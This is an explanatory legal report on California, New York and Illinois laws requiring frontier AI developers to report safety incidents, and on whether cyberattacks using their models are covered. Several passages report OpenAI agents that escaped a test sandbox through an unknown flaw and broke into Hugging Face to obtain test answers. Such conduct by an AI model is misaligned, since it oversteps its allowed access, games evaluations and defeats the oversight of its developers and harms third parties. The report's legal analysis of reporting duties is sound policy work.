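# Legal duties of AI developers to report cyber misuse of their own models

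## What does it mean for an AI developer to report misuse of its model?

An AI developer reports misuse when it tells a public authority that someone has used its model to carry out or help with a cyberattack. Some developers publish accounts of such attacks voluntarily, but legal duties to report are newer. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, was the first American statute to require developers of the most advanced models to report safety incidents to a state. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027, and the European Union's AI Act also contains a reporting duty. None of these laws requires developers to report every attack in which their models are used.

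### What a developer can see

Most users of leading AI models reach them over the internet, through a chat website or an API (an interface by which other companies' software calls the model). The models run on servers that the developer owns or rents, so the developer's systems process both what users write and what the model returns. Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* covers names, email addresses, phone numbers, payment details, prompts, outputs, and technical records such as IP addresses, device types and times of access. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) lists much the same data and states that the company monitors content on its platforms to prevent misuse. Both policies are written mainly for consumers. A business customer's own contract governs what it sends through the API, and the terms can differ.

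The record is most detailed when the user is running an agent, which is a model joined to software that lets it take actions such as running a command, opening a web page or editing a file. The model writes out an action (a tool call), the software carries it out and sends back the result, and the model uses that result to produce the next action. If an attacker runs an agent on a hosted model, each tool call and its result pass through the developer's service. The requests may then contain, in order, the scan of the target's network, the password that worked and the files retrieved.

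A victim sees much less at first. Intruders try to blend in with ordinary traffic, and much of their work, such as choosing a target or writing malicious code, happens before anything touches the victim's network. A developer can sometimes see that stage. Forrester's *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity’s Cynicism Problem* goes further and argues that only the model providers have this view of how attackers use AI.

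The developer does not always know about misuse first. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that its own agents were responsible (Arnold and Llerena, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, 2026). A developer may also be able to read an attacker's instructions without being able to tell, as the victim can, whether the attack worked.

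It is hard for outsiders to establish how much misuse developers find. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes the company's process. Leads come from detection tools, enforcement staff, outside partners and public sources. Investigators then review the activity and try to identify who is behind it, and the company bans the accounts. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking the cyber rules in its usage policy. This figure is a count of accounts at one company, not of attacks, and it excludes users whose misuse went undetected.

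A developer's ability to report misuse depends on it running the model. A model's weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model privately, and some developers, including Meta and DeepSeek, have published theirs for anyone to download. SecurityBuzz's *Criminal AI Is Easier to Find—and Harder to Monitor* reports that once a model runs on a private machine, its provider can neither see the interaction nor cut off access, although security software at the victim's end may still detect the attack. The same article cites a count by the security company ThreatDown of more than 22 million downloads in 30 days across a group of models marketed as having fewer safeguards. Nobody knows how many of those downloads were used at all, or how many were used for crime.

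### Which developers the laws reach

The three state laws apply only to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a very large model. The laws define size by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to produce the model, and set the threshold at 10^26. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would reach that total in just under four months of continuous use. Under the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the total includes later fine-tuning as well as the original training run.

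President Biden's executive order on AI, since rescinded, used the same figure, while the EU AI Act uses 10^25, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), the expert study on which SB 53 draws. Compute is easier to quantify than danger, and the report calls such thresholds imperfect but necessary.

The number of models above the compute threshold should grow even if the law doesn't change. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about ten by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. Some risky models will still fall below the threshold. Singer and Phillips-Robins, in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (2025), gave the example of DeepSeek's models at the time, which they placed below it. US government testers had found those models far easier to hijack or jailbreak (trick into ignoring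 their safeguards) than comparable American ones. If an attacker uses a model like that, state law may not require any developer to report the misuse, because SB 53 only encourages reports about smaller models.

### Misuse, model-initiated attacks and stolen weights

An attack that uses an AI model is misuse if a person directed it, whether the model did as little as polish a deceptive email or as much as carry out nearly every step of an intrusion. That person may be a paying customer, someone who stole a customer's login, or an intruder who broke into a company and used the company's own AI tools against it.

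In a model-initiated attack, nobody misuses the model. The Hugging Face breach is the clearest example. OpenAI's researchers were testing the hacking abilities of two models inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without internet access, and had switched off the filters that normally block high-risk cyber activity. According to Arnold and Llerena, the agents exploited a previously unknown software flaw to get out, then broke into Hugging Face to obtain the answers to the test. OpenAI was operating the models itself, so there was no customer to ban and no user whose privacy was at stake, and any report would have been about its own conduct.

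Theft of a model's weights makes the developer a victim. The thief can run the stolen copy on private machines, so an attack carried out with it would leave no trace in the developer's account records or logs. Bommasani and colleagues describe weights as high-value assets for reasons like this, and noted in 2025 that outsiders often could not tell whether the leading companies had adopted basic protections for them.

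A single episode can combine these, as when a person directs an agent to steal a model's weights. The distinction still matters legally, because SB 53 lists compromised weights and loss of control as separate reportable incidents but has no entry for misuse as such. An attack by a customer is therefore reportable only if it qualifies on some other basis. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) contain the same list.

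### Whom a developer can tell

A mandatory report goes to an office named in the law. In California this is the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), in New York an office within the Department of Financial Services, and in Illinois both the state emergency management agency and the Attorney General. In the European Union, it is the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose models. All three US states exempt these reports from their public-records laws, so the public may never read them.

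Public accounts of misuse are voluntary. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It followed similar reports in March, August and November 2025. Anthropic decides which cases to publish and when, and it also decides what "where appropriate" means when it says it passes intelligence to authorities and industry partners "where appropriate". An operation that it stopped in December could therefore have waited nine months to appear in the series. The newsletter article *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* counts voluntary disclosures by AI companies among the few sources outsiders rely on to understand AI-driven hacking, and warns that these sources could be fragile.

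Telling the victim is more urgent, since the victim can close the security hole, but the incident-reporting sections of the three state laws name only authorities as recipients. Referring a user to the police is a separate kind of report. OpenAI's privacy policy allows the company to share user data with government authorities on several grounds, including its decision, "in our sole discretion", that a user broke its terms or the law. This permits a referral but does not require one. Incident reporting and police referral can overlap in one situation. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the state laws require disclosure to an appropriate authority, which can be the police.

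### How the duty came about

The American laws grew out of a failed bill, California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. Its critics had objected to new liability for harms caused by AI, a requirement that developers be able to shut their models down, and identity checks on customers of cloud computing companies. That same month Newsom asked three academics and policy experts, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to study how the state should govern AI. The resulting California Report appeared on 17 June 2025. It took no position on any bill, but it gave a full argument for what it called adverse-event reporting.

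Bommasani and colleagues observed that no safety policy prevents every harm, so a government needs a way to learn what happens after a product's release. Aircraft incidents, for example, are reported to the National Transportation Safety Board, and health agencies collect reports of reactions after vaccination. Incident reporting suits a technology whose dangers nobody can list in advance, because a regulator can define a reportable event by its harm to life, property or finances, whatever the cause. Reports from several companies may together reveal a weakness that their systems share. A company also bears the burden of reporting only when something has gone wrong.

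The same authors describe what could make such a system fail. Reports take staff time to read, and the authors cite an estimate that handling mandatory reports of cyber incidents would cost the federal cybersecurity agency CISA billions of dollars over ten years, though they expect the benefits to be far larger. People also under-report, even where the law requires a report, as some evidence on vaccine reactions suggests. The authors think reporting works best when the reporter and the regulator both want the risk dealt with, or when the law offers the reporter some protection in return.

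A developer has good reason to want attackers off its service, but reporting them to a regulator may also mean admitting that its safeguards failed. Arnold and Llerena defend mandatory reporting on the related grounds that companies know far more about the technology than governments do and might otherwise be reluctant to disclose serious incidents.

Bommasani and colleagues recommended mandatory reporting by developers and voluntary reporting by users. They wanted the list of reportable harms to start narrow and to change after periodic review, since overly broad criteria in other fields had sometimes produced so many unhelpful reports that the useful ones were hard to find. They thought privacy would rarely be an obstacle to the transparency they proposed, except where it involved detailed usage data. A full account of how a customer carried out an attack would consist of such data.

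In July 2025 the European Commission published its code of practice for general-purpose AI. Developers can use this voluntary code to show that they comply with the AI Act, including its duty to report serious incidents.

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The law firm Goodwin, in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), describes the vetoed SB 1047 as a stricter version of the act. In the act's opening findings, the legislature cited the California Report, named AI-enabled hacking among the possible sources of catastrophe, and said that not every developer was voluntarily providing consistent and sufficient information. The act follows the report's advice in part. It requires developers to report a short list of incidents and allows members of the public to report them. Singer, a lead writer of the California Report, and Phillips-Robins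 noted that the bar for a report was much higher than in earlier drafts of the bill. They thought this would spare companies some work but might also leave governments less able to deal with future harms.

New York's legislature had passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, and that version set a lower bar than California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed the amendment containing those changes on 27 March 2026. The amendment replaced the original article with a text that adopts California's definition of a reportable incident word for word. Illinois followed when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, ten days before Hugging Face announced its breach. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* traces much of that act to the California and New York laws, but notes that Illinois is the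 first state to require independent safety audits of frontier developers.

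## Which incidents must be reported in California?

SB 53 obliges frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to Cal OES. The term covers four kinds of event, and a cyberattack that a person carries out with a model's help usually fits none of them. The enacted text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), lists the four in section 22757.11 of the Business and Professions Code:

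1. Someone accesses, alters or copies out a frontier model's weights without authorization, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk, as the act defines it, materializes and does harm.
3. A frontier model gets out of control, and someone dies or suffers injury as a result.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, and it must show that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

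New York and Illinois adopted the same list, so its ambiguities will matter in three states from January 2027.

The entries on weights, loss of control and deception mostly do not cover ordinary misuse. A criminal who uses a model through a stolen customer login has no access to its weights. If a thief copies the weights and later uses them to attack a hospital, the weights entry applies only if someone is killed or injured. The act does not define loss of control, but a model that does what its user asks, even when the request is criminal, is hard to describe as out of control. The deception entry could cover a hacker who has a model disguise its output so that the developer's filters miss it, because the act does not require the model to deceive on its own initiative. But the episode would also have to show an increase in catastrophic risk. Whether a developer must report misuse therefore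 depends mostly on what counts as a catastrophic risk.

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The definition sets several conditions, and all of them must hold. The risk must be foreseeable and material. It must be a risk that the developer's work on the model, including storing or deploying it, will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. That harm must arise from a single incident. In that incident, the model must do at least one of these things:

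- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
- evade the control of its developer or its user

The weapons clause covers help given to a person, such as a terrorist who makes a nerve agent on a model's advice, but the cyberattack clause covers only attacks that the model carries out itself, without supervision. It does not cover a hacker who gets expert-level help from a model to shut down a power grid, even if the blackout kills hundreds of people.

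An earlier version of the bill would have covered that hacker. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis for a hearing on 16 July, describes that version. The bill's list of dangerous capabilities then included the capacity to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", with no condition about human involvement. By September the legislature had removed the word "assist" and added the condition about oversight, which weighs against reading the act to cover assisted attacks.

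It is less clear how much human involvement takes an attack outside the clause. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* concludes that the act does not cover a cyberattack that a human directs the model to commit, "no matter how large the scale". This goes slightly further than the act's wording, which mentions oversight, intervention and supervision but not direction. A person oversees, intervenes or supervises while the work is under way. An attacker who gives an agent one instruction and leaves it to choose its own victims for a week has directed the attack but hardly supervised it.

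The committee's September analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), gives some support for including that case. It explains the clause by citing the ability of frontier models to operate with "minimal or no human prompting", and "minimal" prompting could include an opening instruction. By contrast, an attacker who picks each target, reads what the agent brings back and approves the next step is clearly supervising. Many real attacks will be somewhere between these two cases, and the act does not define "meaningful" or specify whose oversight counts. Presumably it means the attacker's, because otherwise a developer could exclude an autonomous attack from the definition by having its own staff watch it.

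Even with a clear definition, the developer might lack the facts to apply it. Its logs contain the messages that reached the model, but a series of short replies telling an agent to continue could come from a criminal monitoring the agent's work or from a script.

The clause on evading control seems a poor fit for jailbreaking. A lawyer could argue that a jailbroken model has evaded its developer's control, whatever its user wanted, because developers forbid criminal hacking and train their models to refuse it. But serious misuse nearly always involves getting past a safeguard, so on this reading the condition about human oversight would exclude almost no serious misuse. "Evading" also describes a model that escapes human control better than one whose safeguards a person has bypassed.

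### How much harm must occur

The phrase "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" can be read in two ways. Under the stricter reading, a catastrophic risk materializes only once more than 50 people have died or been seriously injured, or losses have exceeded $1 billion. Under the looser reading, it materializes when the feared event begins, and any harm that follows is reportable. Suppose an unsupervised agent starts wiping the payment systems of several banks, which could foreseeably cost billions, and the banks stop it after $40 million of damage. The developer would have to report this only under the looser reading.

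The looser reading has some support in the text. The entry refers to "harm" without specifying an amount. In the act's findings, the legislature said that prompt reports should inform authorities of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety", which is difficult if the duty to report begins only once the catastrophe is complete. The act also requires a liberal construction in line with its purposes.

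The stricter reading seems more likely to prevail, partly because it fits ordinary English better. If the risk is that a model will contribute to a billion dollars of damage, then it did not materialize in an attack that caused $40 million. The drafting history also supports this reading, because the last amendments limited other entries on the list to cases of actual injury. A cautious company might report the smaller attack anyway, since the act sets no penalty for reporting too much.

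Neither reading covers a near miss that causes no loss. The Institute for Law & AI points out that deception of the developer is the only reportable incident that does not depend on harm. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* criticizes the act because a developer that learns of a risk likely to turn into real harm need not report its specifics or act on it until the harm has occurred. State officials have also treated the threshold as high. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that officials said the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face did not meet it.

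Both readings also require that the risk was foreseeable. A company could argue that nobody expected its model to behave as it did, so even an enormous loss did not result from a "foreseeable" risk. Large frontier developers would struggle to argue this about hacking. They must publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments with each new frontier model, and if an assessment had listed autonomous cyberattacks as a risk, it would be strong evidence against them.

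### One incident or many

The harm must arise from "a single incident". The July version of the bill counted harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", which would have let the state add up the losses from a long criminal campaign. The shorter phrase probably does not allow this. The Institute for Law & AI gives the example of a model that could kill hundreds of people, but in several unconnected ways and at different times. A court might treat these as separate incidents, in which case the risk might not legally be catastrophic.

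The enacted text no longer refers to a course of conduct, which matters because cybercrime often does its damage through many modest thefts. A gang that uses agents to rob 500 companies one after another over six months, for example, has pursued a course of conduct. A program that spreads by itself between networks is easier to call a single incident, since each break-in leads to the next, but a developer could still argue that each victim suffered a separate incident.

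The act does not define "materially contribute" either. A model can materially contribute to harm without being its only or main cause. Its contribution is surely material if it discovers the unknown flaw through which an attacker enters, but probably not if it corrects the grammar of a deceptive email and conventional software carries out the rest of the attack.

Cases between these depend on what the attacker could have done without the model. The committee's September analysis cites the California Report's advice to focus on "marginal risk", meaning danger beyond what earlier technology already posed. A developer could use that advice to argue that its model contributed little to an attack any competent hacker could have mounted with existing tools. The counterargument is that the model also contributes when it increases an attack's speed and scale. If a hacker who could have robbed only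 one company alone robbed 50 with an agent's help, most of the loss resulted from that help.

### Two invented attacks

In one attack, a criminal group uses an agent to break into a payment company. Members of the group choose the victim, read what the agent finds and approve each major step. They steal or destroy property worth $2 billion.

In the other, a worm (a program that spreads itself between computers) calls a frontier model to work out how to enter each new network. Nobody supervises the worm, which damages 300 firms at an average cost of $4 million each, or $1.2 billion in total.

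The developer would not have to report the $2 billion theft, because the group supervised the agent throughout. It would have to report the worm if the risk was foreseeable and the 300 break-ins count as one incident. If each break-in counts as a separate incident, the developer would not have to report any of them, because the largest loss from a single break-in is about $4 million, or 1/250 of the threshold.

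The kind of loss also matters, because under section 22757.16 a fall in the value of equity does not count as damage to or loss of property. If a fifth of the worm's $1.2 billion cost came from falls in the victims' share prices, the countable loss would be $960 million, just short of the threshold. "Property" includes intangible property, so stolen money and destroyed data should qualify. Sales lost while a firm's systems are down are harder to classify, and they can make up much of the cost of a cyberattack.

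The supervised attack would still not be reportable if the same group had shut down a hospital network and 60 patients had died, because the cyberattack clause covers only attacks carried out without meaningful supervision. The entries on weights and loss of control require only one injury, but they would not apply because nobody stole the weights or lost control of the model.

### What the definition excludes

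Three exclusions further narrow the definition of catastrophic risk. One excludes risks from information that a model outputs if much the same information is publicly available from a source other than a foundation model. This would cover the risk from a model repeating a published description of a software flaw.

The exclusion should not apply when an agent goes on to exploit the flaw, because it covers only risks from information, and the danger then comes from what the agent does to a victim's computers. This is so even though the agent's commands are technically text that the model outputs, and many of them resemble examples in public manuals.

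Another exclusion covers lawful activity of the federal government, such as an authorized military cyber operation. The last exclusion covers harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to it. This repeats a condition in the main definition but gives developers a clearer argument when an attacker has used a model alongside conventional hacking tools.

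### How the legislature narrowed the list

The bill that the Assembly committee considered in July 2025 would have covered far more incidents than the version Governor Newsom signed in September. Only the change to the casualty threshold broadened the bill's coverage.

| | Bill in early July 2025 | Enacted text |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | The model conducts or assists in one | The model conducts one without meaningful human oversight |
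| Scale of a catastrophe | Over 100 dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion | Over 50 dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion |
| How harm adds up | Single incident, scheme or course of conduct | Single incident |
| Compromised weights | Always reportable | Reportable if death or bodily injury results |
| Loss of control | Reportable if it causes death, injury or financial damage | Reportable if it causes death or bodily injury |
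| Deception of the developer | Reportable outside a test designed to elicit it | Must also show materially increased catastrophic risk |
| Recipient | Attorney General | Cal OES |

The committee's September analysis attributes the narrowing to "opposition concerns". It lists amendments that limited some incidents to those that cause actual harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The amendments also removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. According to the forum post *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, the last round of changes added the requirement of death or bodily injury for both compromised weights and loss of control. Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that technology industry lobbying had weakened the law.

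To illustrate the change to the entry on weights, suppose intruders copy a frontier model's weights and use them to steal $500 million from banks. Under the July bill, the developer would have had to report the copying within 15 days of discovering it, even if the thieves had not yet attacked anyone. Under the enacted text, the developer does not have to report the copying even after the bank thefts, because nobody was injured and the loss is below $1 billion.

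The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations also asked the legislature to exempt developers from responsibility for models that unaffiliated parties had substantially modified, in a letter reproduced in the September analysis. The enacted text has no such exemption. If a developer publishes a frontier model's weights and an unaffiliated party adapts the model for crime, a resulting incident could still "pertain" to the developer's model, though the developer may never hear of it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reported that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, now wanted California to strengthen it.

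### Deadlines and contents of a report

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. The act does not define "discovering", which matters when evidence of an attack accumulates slowly. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

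The wording leaves some doubt about whether the 24-hour disclosure replaces the 15-day report, because the act makes the longer deadline "subject to" the shorter one. According to the committee's September analysis, a developer that has alerted law enforcement must still report to Cal OES within 15 days. This makes sense because law enforcement can act against an immediate danger, while Cal OES compiles a record of incidents across the industry.

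The 24-hour rule provides limited early warning because it applies only once a critical safety incident exists, and most entries in that definition require that someone has already been harmed. The Institute for Law & AI also reads the rule this way, with deception as the exception. If a developer sees an agent moving through a hospital's network before any patient has been hurt, the act probably does not require the developer to notify anyone. Imminent financial loss does not trigger the 24-hour deadline.

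Cal OES must provide a way to report that includes four items:

- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
- a short and plain statement describing it
- whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model

The act does not expressly require a developer to report the attacker's identity, the victims' names, or technical details such as IP addresses that would help other companies detect the same attacker. The developer could include these in its description. The requirement to give reasons may be the hardest to meet, because the developer has to decide within 15 days whether an attack was unsupervised and how much damage it did.

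The industry groups raised a version of this problem before the bill passed, arguing that a company might not know all the facts within 15 days. They asked for flexibility and for 60 days to correct violations. The legislature did not grant the 60 days. The act allows a developer to file an amended report when it learns more, but does not require one. A developer that reports an attack in its first week could therefore leave a mistaken early account uncorrected, at least under the reporting section.

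The reporting duty covers every frontier developer, whatever its revenue. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that SB 53 is also not limited to models developed or operated in California, while New York's law applies only to models developed or operated at least partly in that state.

### What California does with a report

Developers file reports through a confidential online portal. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page, which belongs to the state's Cybersecurity Integration Center, links to the portal and invites the public to use it too. Cal OES must review every report from a developer but can choose whether to review one from the public, so a victim who suspects a particular model was involved has no assurance that an official will read their report.

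The legislature exempted reports from the public-records law because, it said, they could contain information that would threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. The exemption does not stop the developer from publishing its own account.

Cal OES and the Attorney General may pass reports to the legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. Before doing so, they must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. The act does not expressly authorize either office to warn a victim or another AI company. The Institute for Law & AI observes that the act also does not give Cal OES clear powers to make a developer change its behavior. If a report reveals a weakness that several companies' models share, Cal OES may have to rely on persuasion to get it fixed.

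From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must send the legislature and the Governor an annual report with anonymized and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The committee's September analysis describes the report as a public summary, although the act does not require publication. Anonymity will be difficult to preserve if only a handful of companies are subject to the law. The report may also contain very little, because few events qualify. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement the act, argues that the law's purpose is to generate evidence about AI risks, and that California still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents.

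A federal reporting system could eventually replace the state's. Cal OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its standards for incident reporting are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, and if it is intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard, and California will treat it as compliant to the extent that it does.

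The federal standard does not have to require reports to California, so the state could stop receiving incident reports directly. It could still enforce the standard, because a developer that opts in and then violates it also violates the California act, even if the standard comes from a non-binding guidance document. Cal OES must withdraw the designation if the federal standard stops meeting the conditions.

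### Penalties and published promises

A large frontier developer that fails to report faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. These developers have annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum for one violation is less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. The industry groups nevertheless called $1 million excessive for what might be a paperwork error.

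The penalty section names only large frontier developers. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes it the same way. A smaller frontier developer must report the same incidents on the same deadlines, but the act sets no fine for failing to do so. In January 2026 the Institute for Law & AI knew of only two frontier developers from public information, OpenAI and xAI, and counted only OpenAI as large. On that count, which is probably out of date, California could have fined only one company for failing to report.

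The state may depend on employees to tell it about unreported incidents. California law protects any employee who tells a government agency about a suspected violation, including a failure to report under SB 53. SB 53 adds protection for "covered" employees, those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can also warn the Attorney General or a federal authority of a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has not broken the law.

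Section 1107 of the Labor Code, in the whistleblower chapter, defines a critical safety incident more broadly and includes theft of weights that causes only property damage. The chapter uses the term to identify covered employees, so an engineer who guards a model's weights has a stronger claim to be covered. The broader definition does not expand the company's duty to report. If thieves use stolen weights to cause $300 million of damage and nobody is hurt, the theft is a critical safety incident under the whistleblower chapter, but the company does not have to report it to Cal OES.

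Large frontier developers also have an indirect duty that could in principle cover more misuse than the reporting section does. Each must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document describing how it manages catastrophic risks, including how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. The $1 million penalty applies if it doesn't comply with its framework. For example, a company might promise in its framework to notify the authorities within three days whenever it finds a customer using its model to break into a hospital. SB 53 would not otherwise require that report, but the Attorney General could sue the company for failing to make it.

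Companies have little incentive to promise more than the law requires. The framework only has to describe the company's approach to incidents that meet the statutory definition. The July version of the bill would have required more detail, including whom the developer would notify of an incident and when, but the enacted text omits both. A company can also weaken its framework later, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

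In November 2026, California's Attorney General brought the first major case, suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company failed to follow its own internal policies. That failure could violate SB 53 if the policies were part of a published framework, but the first page of the complaint instead cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws.

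## How do the New York and Illinois laws differ from California's?

From 1 January 2027, New York and Illinois will require developers to report the same incidents as California, but within 72 hours instead of 15 days. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the final text of the RAISE Act, repeats California's four kinds of critical safety incident and its definition of catastrophic risk. The Illinois General Assembly's act does too. The two laws therefore cover cyberattacks that a person supervises no more than California's does, however much damage the attacks do.

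| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Time to report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| What starts the clock | Discovering the incident | Determining that an incident has occurred, or learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it has | Learning facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred |
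| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Recipient | Cal OES | Office within the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| General power to add reporting rules | No | Yes | No |
| Independent audits | No | No | Yearly, from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
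| Territorial limit on reporting | None | Model developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state | None |
| First annual report on incidents | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2029 |

### When the 72 hours begin

In New York, a developer has 72 hours to report, counted from either "a determination that a critical safety incident has occurred" or "learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. The act does not specify which event controls if they happen on different days, but a developer would be unwise to wait for the later one. Facts that support a reasonable belief usually emerge before a company finishes its inquiry, so the reasonable-belief wording would have no effect if the company could always count from its own determination.

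Illinois uses only the reasonable-belief test. In both states, the test seems to depend on what the facts support rather than on what anyone at the company has concluded, so a developer could not delay the reporting deadline by putting off a decision.

Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that New York Governor Hochul proposed California's 15-day deadline and wanted to require a report only when an incident had definitely taken place. Legislative leaders won back the 72-hour deadline and the reasonable-belief test from the bill they had passed in June 2025.

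The shorter reporting period still gives little early warning, because it starts only when the developer has reason to believe an incident has already occurred.

Both states kept California's 24-hour rule for imminent danger, which applies only once the developer "discovers" the danger, and neither added the reasonable-belief test to it. A company could therefore argue that this rule requires firmer knowledge than the less urgent reporting duty, though that reading is hard to reconcile with the rule's purpose.

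New York also kept California's phrase making the longer deadline "subject to" the shorter one. The law firm Wiley, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), reads the phrase as requiring both reports, as the California committee's staff did. Illinois left the phrase out, which makes it clearer that both of its duties apply.

### One attack, three deadlines

Suppose the unsupervised worm described earlier, which did $1.2 billion of damage to 300 firms, struck in April 2027. Assume that the risk was foreseeable, that the break-ins count as one incident, and that a catastrophic risk materializes only once losses exceed $1 billion. All times are Pacific.

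- **Monday 5 April, 9:00.** The developer notices a program using its model to enter company networks. Known losses are $200 million, so no clock starts.
- **Monday 12 April, 14:00.** The logs now show that nobody was supervising the worm, and victims' estimates put the damage above $1 billion. The 72 hours begin in New York and Illinois.
- **Tuesday 13 April, 9:00.** The developer learns that the worm is shutting down equipment that keeps hospital patients alive. The 24 hours begin in all three states.
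- **Wednesday 14 April, 9:00.** The developer must have told the police or another appropriate authority about the danger to patients.
- **Thursday 15 April, 14:00.** Reports are due at New York's office and at both Illinois recipients.
- **Monday 19 April, 10:00.** The developer's lawyers finish their review and determine that the attack was a critical safety incident.
- **Tuesday 27 April.** The report to Cal OES is due, if the developer "discovered" the incident on 12 April.
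- **Tuesday 4 May.** The report to Cal OES is due, if discovery came only with the lawyers' determination.

If the developer had counted New York's 72 hours from the lawyers' determination, it would have filed on 22 April, almost a week late. California would receive its report 12 to 19 days after New York and Illinois.

One call to the FBI might satisfy the 24-hour rule in all three states, since each law allows the report to go to any appropriate authority. A developer covered by all three laws still needs to file a separate, fuller report in each state, because no state accepts another's report in place of its own. It will have to write the first of these within 72 hours, and could send the same account to Cal OES early.

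Neither the New York act nor the Illinois act specifies whether a developer must report an incident that happened in 2026 if the developer learns of it only after the changeover on 1 January 2027.

### The cyber incidents that New York dropped

The June 2025 bill would have required reports of many more attacks. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, its term "safety incident" covered known cases of "critical harm" (mass casualties or enormous financial damage) and events suggesting that a model could cause such harm. Examples included unauthorized access to a model's weights and a model acting without a user's request.

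The bill also listed malicious use of weights and unauthorized use of a model, and some guides to the law still include these categories. The National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), published on 2 January, presents them as part of the version that will take effect in 2027. Lawmakers introduced the amendment four days later, and it does not include either category.

At least three kinds of cyber incident dropped out as a result:

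- **Theft of weights that injures nobody.** Under the June bill, a developer would have had to report a theft that pointed to a danger of critical harm, even if the thieves had not yet used the model. The final act requires a death or injury.
- **A model-initiated attack with limited damage.** An agent that broke out of a test and entered another company's systems would have fit the June bill's example of a model acting without a user's request. The final act usually would not cover it.
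- **Use of a model by someone with no right to it.** Suppose an intruder used a stolen customer login to direct an agent into a power company's control system, and engineers stopped the attack before the lights went out. This was probably reportable under the June bill as unauthorized use that could have led to critical harm. It is not reportable under the final act, because a person directed the agent step by step and nobody was hurt.

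It is less certain whether "unauthorized use" would also have covered a paying customer. Developers forbid criminal hacking in their terms, so a customer who does it is arguably using the model without authorization, but the phrase more naturally describes someone who should not have had access. Either way, the June bill would not have required a report about every deceptive email, because the event had to suggest a risk of critical harm.

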